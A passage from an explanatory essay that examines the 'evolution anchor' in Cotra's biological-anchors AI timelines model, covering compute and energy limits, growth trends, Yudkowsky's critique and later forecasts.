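| 10^44 | surroundings add three | about 2310 |
| 10^47 | surroundings add six | about 2540 |
| 10^60 | simulating atoms adds 19 | about 3550 |

The last three dates are not credible as literal forecasts, since growth of 3% a year until 3550 would make the economy about 5 × 10^19 times as large as in 2020. They show that the evolution anchor is already close to the most computation that would ever be affordable under the model's assumptions, so a modest underestimate of the anchor moves the date from this century to beyond any period we can forecast. Correcting for the possibility that evolution was lucky could have the same effect. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil put this correction at no more than six orders of magnitude. He also argued that it might be zero, if everything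 relevant to general intelligence evolved in the last ten million years.

A late start brings the date forward by only about 30 years, because available computation in the model would grow by the orders of magnitude it saves fairly quickly anyway. Adding the same number of orders of magnitude to the computation required would delay the date by more than 450 years.

The caps matter more than the growth rates here. If algorithms improved threefold every year instead of doubling every two to three years, the savings would reach their cap of 10^5 around 2031 instead of the early 2060s. The run from apes would then become affordable in about 2038. The date for 10^41 FLOP would still be 2078, because hardware would have to get cheaper first.

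Cotra's cap of 10^24 FLOP per dollar is also optimistic about energy. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules. Getting 10^24 FLOP from that energy would require chips about 28,000 times as efficient as today's, even if the chips were free. Such chips would be within a factor of 12 to 120 of the Landauer limit. If efficiency stopped improving at 100 times today's level, the cost of electricity alone would delay the 10^41 FLOP run by about 190 years.

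### Why present growth can't simply continue

Effective training computation has grown much faster than Cotra expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, gives Epoch's measurements. The computation used in the largest runs has grown 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms have made it three times as effective each year. Together, effective computation has grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the roughly 3.6-fold Cotra expected.

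If this growth continued from Grok 4, effective computation would reach 10^41 FLOP around 2039. Without improvements in algorithms, it would take until about 2051. But the 2051 run would need 2 × 10^14 times as much computation as Grok 4. Even if the price of computation halved every two and a half years, a run that cost $500 million in 2025 would, at that scale, cost nearly 10^20 dollars by 2051, or almost a million times the world's yearly output.

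The 2039 date looks less absurd but has similar problems. The run would use about as much energy as the world uses in a year, assuming that chip efficiency doubled every two and a half years. Algorithms would have to become over four million times as efficient, well past Cotra's cap. And the measured progress in algorithms is in training language models, not in simulating animals and their surroundings.

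Developers have also lengthened their training runs, but they can't do so indefinitely because a run that takes several years would be out of date before it finished. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts that growth in computation will start slowing around 2029. Memory may be another bottleneck. A commenter on *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* pointed out that the amount of memory a dollar buys had grown by only about 18% a year since 2010, compared with the 32% that Cotra assumed for computation. At 18%, a millionfold increase takes over 80 years instead of 50.

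### An upper bound or a likely date?

People have used the evolution anchor in two ways. The more modest use is as a loose upper bound. Researchers may well find a route to general intelligence that needs much less computation, but if they don't, they can repeat evolution, so 10^41 FLOP should be enough. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, called Cotra's report the forecast he found most informative about transformative AI, and he emphasised the anchor's use as a bound. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who defended her estimate in the forum discussion of Sempere's post, also emphasised this use. He thought that adding six orders of magnitude to the estimate would hardly change the overall forecast.

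The other use is to treat the anchor as a likely requirement and derive a date from it. Sempere told Kokotajlo that the anchor had been a particularly forceful argument for a substantial chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe this century, even for people who might otherwise be very sceptical. Kokotajlo was surprised that anyone gave the anchor so much weight. He thought people should not treat it as a likely date, but agreed that a few extra orders of magnitude matter for those who did.

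Ahuja and Schmidt give a good reason not to use the evolution anchor as a likely date. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which the worms in Cotra's estimate would perform in about two seconds. If the anchor were a realistic guide to what intelligence requires, GPT-4 should have been about as impressive as what evolution achieves in that time. They also report that Marius Hobbhahn would lower the anchor's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. That would reduce its contribution to the 2100 forecast from five percentage points to one and a half.

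Even as an upper bound, the anchor works only if someone can build the initial state. If that state lacks something essential, R is infinite, so neither 10^41 nor 10^50 FLOP would be enough. More computation would let the designer try more initial states, but the designer would still have to think of the right one or design a search that includes it.

Cotra explicitly made a related assumption, which Ahuja and Schmidt quote: researchers with enough computation and data could likely work out how to use 2020 methods within a few years of trying. She added that her model would not be useful to anyone who thought this improbable. The assumption concerns what researchers can figure out, so counts of worms or neurons provide no evidence for it.

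So a rerun of evolution can't begin until the computation is affordable and the initial state can be built. In the simplified model, starting with apes makes the computation affordable in 2047 instead of 2078. But it probably means the initial state would be ready later, since the designers would need to reconstruct an extinct animal and its forest. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of when that might be possible. If there were only a one-in-four chance that anyone could do it by 2100, the chance of success this century by this route would be at most 25%, even with affordable computation in 2047.

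### Yudkowsky's criticism

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI safety, argued against the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he argued that AI advances through new paradigms, such as the transformer networks behind modern language models, and that we can't forecast these by extrapolating from current algorithms. No amount of computation would have made the 1960s chatbot ELIZA perform like GPT-3. Ahuja and Schmidt also report a comparison by Alexander, who imagined a Victorian scientist trying to predict spaceships by working out when ships would be as large as the moon.

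Yudkowsky thought new paradigms would make AI arrive sooner than Cotra forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that he once offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He reluctantly allowed that the right figure for training might lie between evolution and a human childhood. *Bio Anchors*, a repost of that review, explains that evolution stands for blind chance eventually finding something good, and childhood for an intelligent learner getting as much as possible out of its experience. Yudkowsky expected new paradigms to move AI from the first towards the second.

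Carl Shulman and others replied that new paradigms depend on computation. They argued that hardware determines the pace of progress because researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computing power fairly soon after it becomes available. Epoch AI similarly notes in its summary of Cotra's report that researchers had proposed many of the methods behind deep learning decades before anyone had the computing power to make them competitive.

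Events have so far supported Cotra on this question. Alexander's 2026 review finds that progress has stayed fairly smooth and measurable, without the kind of break Yudkowsky seemed to expect. But Yudkowsky looks right that AI would come sooner than Cotra's date. He had argued that either deep learning would succeed early or people would find something better first.

If Yudkowsky is right about paradigms, the evolution anchor is a poor guide to when AI will arrive, but 10^41 FLOP might still be an upper bound on the computation needed. Shulman's reply does not defend that bound. More computing power may lead researchers to better learning algorithms, but it won't give them the facts they need about the starting conditions, such as what an ape ate seven million years ago.

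### The evolution anchor in later forecasts

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, giving it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons, which were unrelated to evolution, were that she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, thought that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected.

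Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, tested how much Cotra's model depended on its assumptions about money and hardware. The inputs came from a 2022 tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Their median forecasts were that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years and that spending would start at $35 million in 2024 and double every 8.4 years. With these numbers, the model gave a median of about 2090 for transformative AI. Even with algorithms 100,000 times as efficient, the largest run in 2100 would amount to about 5 × 10^38 FLOP, 1/200 of what the evolution anchor requires.

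By 2023, Epoch's estimates of the cost of the most expensive training run and of FLOP per dollar already exceeded the superforecasters' predictions for 2024. Cotra's forecast of FLOP per dollar was also wrong, but closer.

By 2025, forecasters had much better evidence than they could get from worms, including Epoch's measurements. According to Alexander's 2026 review, when John Crox put these measurements into an updated version of Cotra's model, it predicted general AI in 2030. Alexander also found that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Removing everything except an estimate based on the human brain barely changes the result. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which is Erdil's figure rather than Cotra's.) The mistake that mattered most was Cotra's estimate of the speed of algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year and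 Epoch measured at 200%. She had said she spent the least time on this part of the model.

Other recent forecasts don't use biological anchors. In 2025, Redwood Research extrapolated the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. If that length doubles every 170 days, AI systems would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability about four years after the forecast. Ahuja and Schmidt observed in 2023 that Cotra's report mattered less than it used to, because people could now extrapolate from what AI systems did.

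The evolution anchor may still be useful to people who expect language models and their successors to stop short of general intelligence. Alexander notes that they are now the main group who expect general intelligence to arrive later than the 2040s. If they are right, rerunning evolution becomes more interesting as a fallback. But in that case researchers would have failed to work out what intelligence requires, which would make the initial state harder to design.
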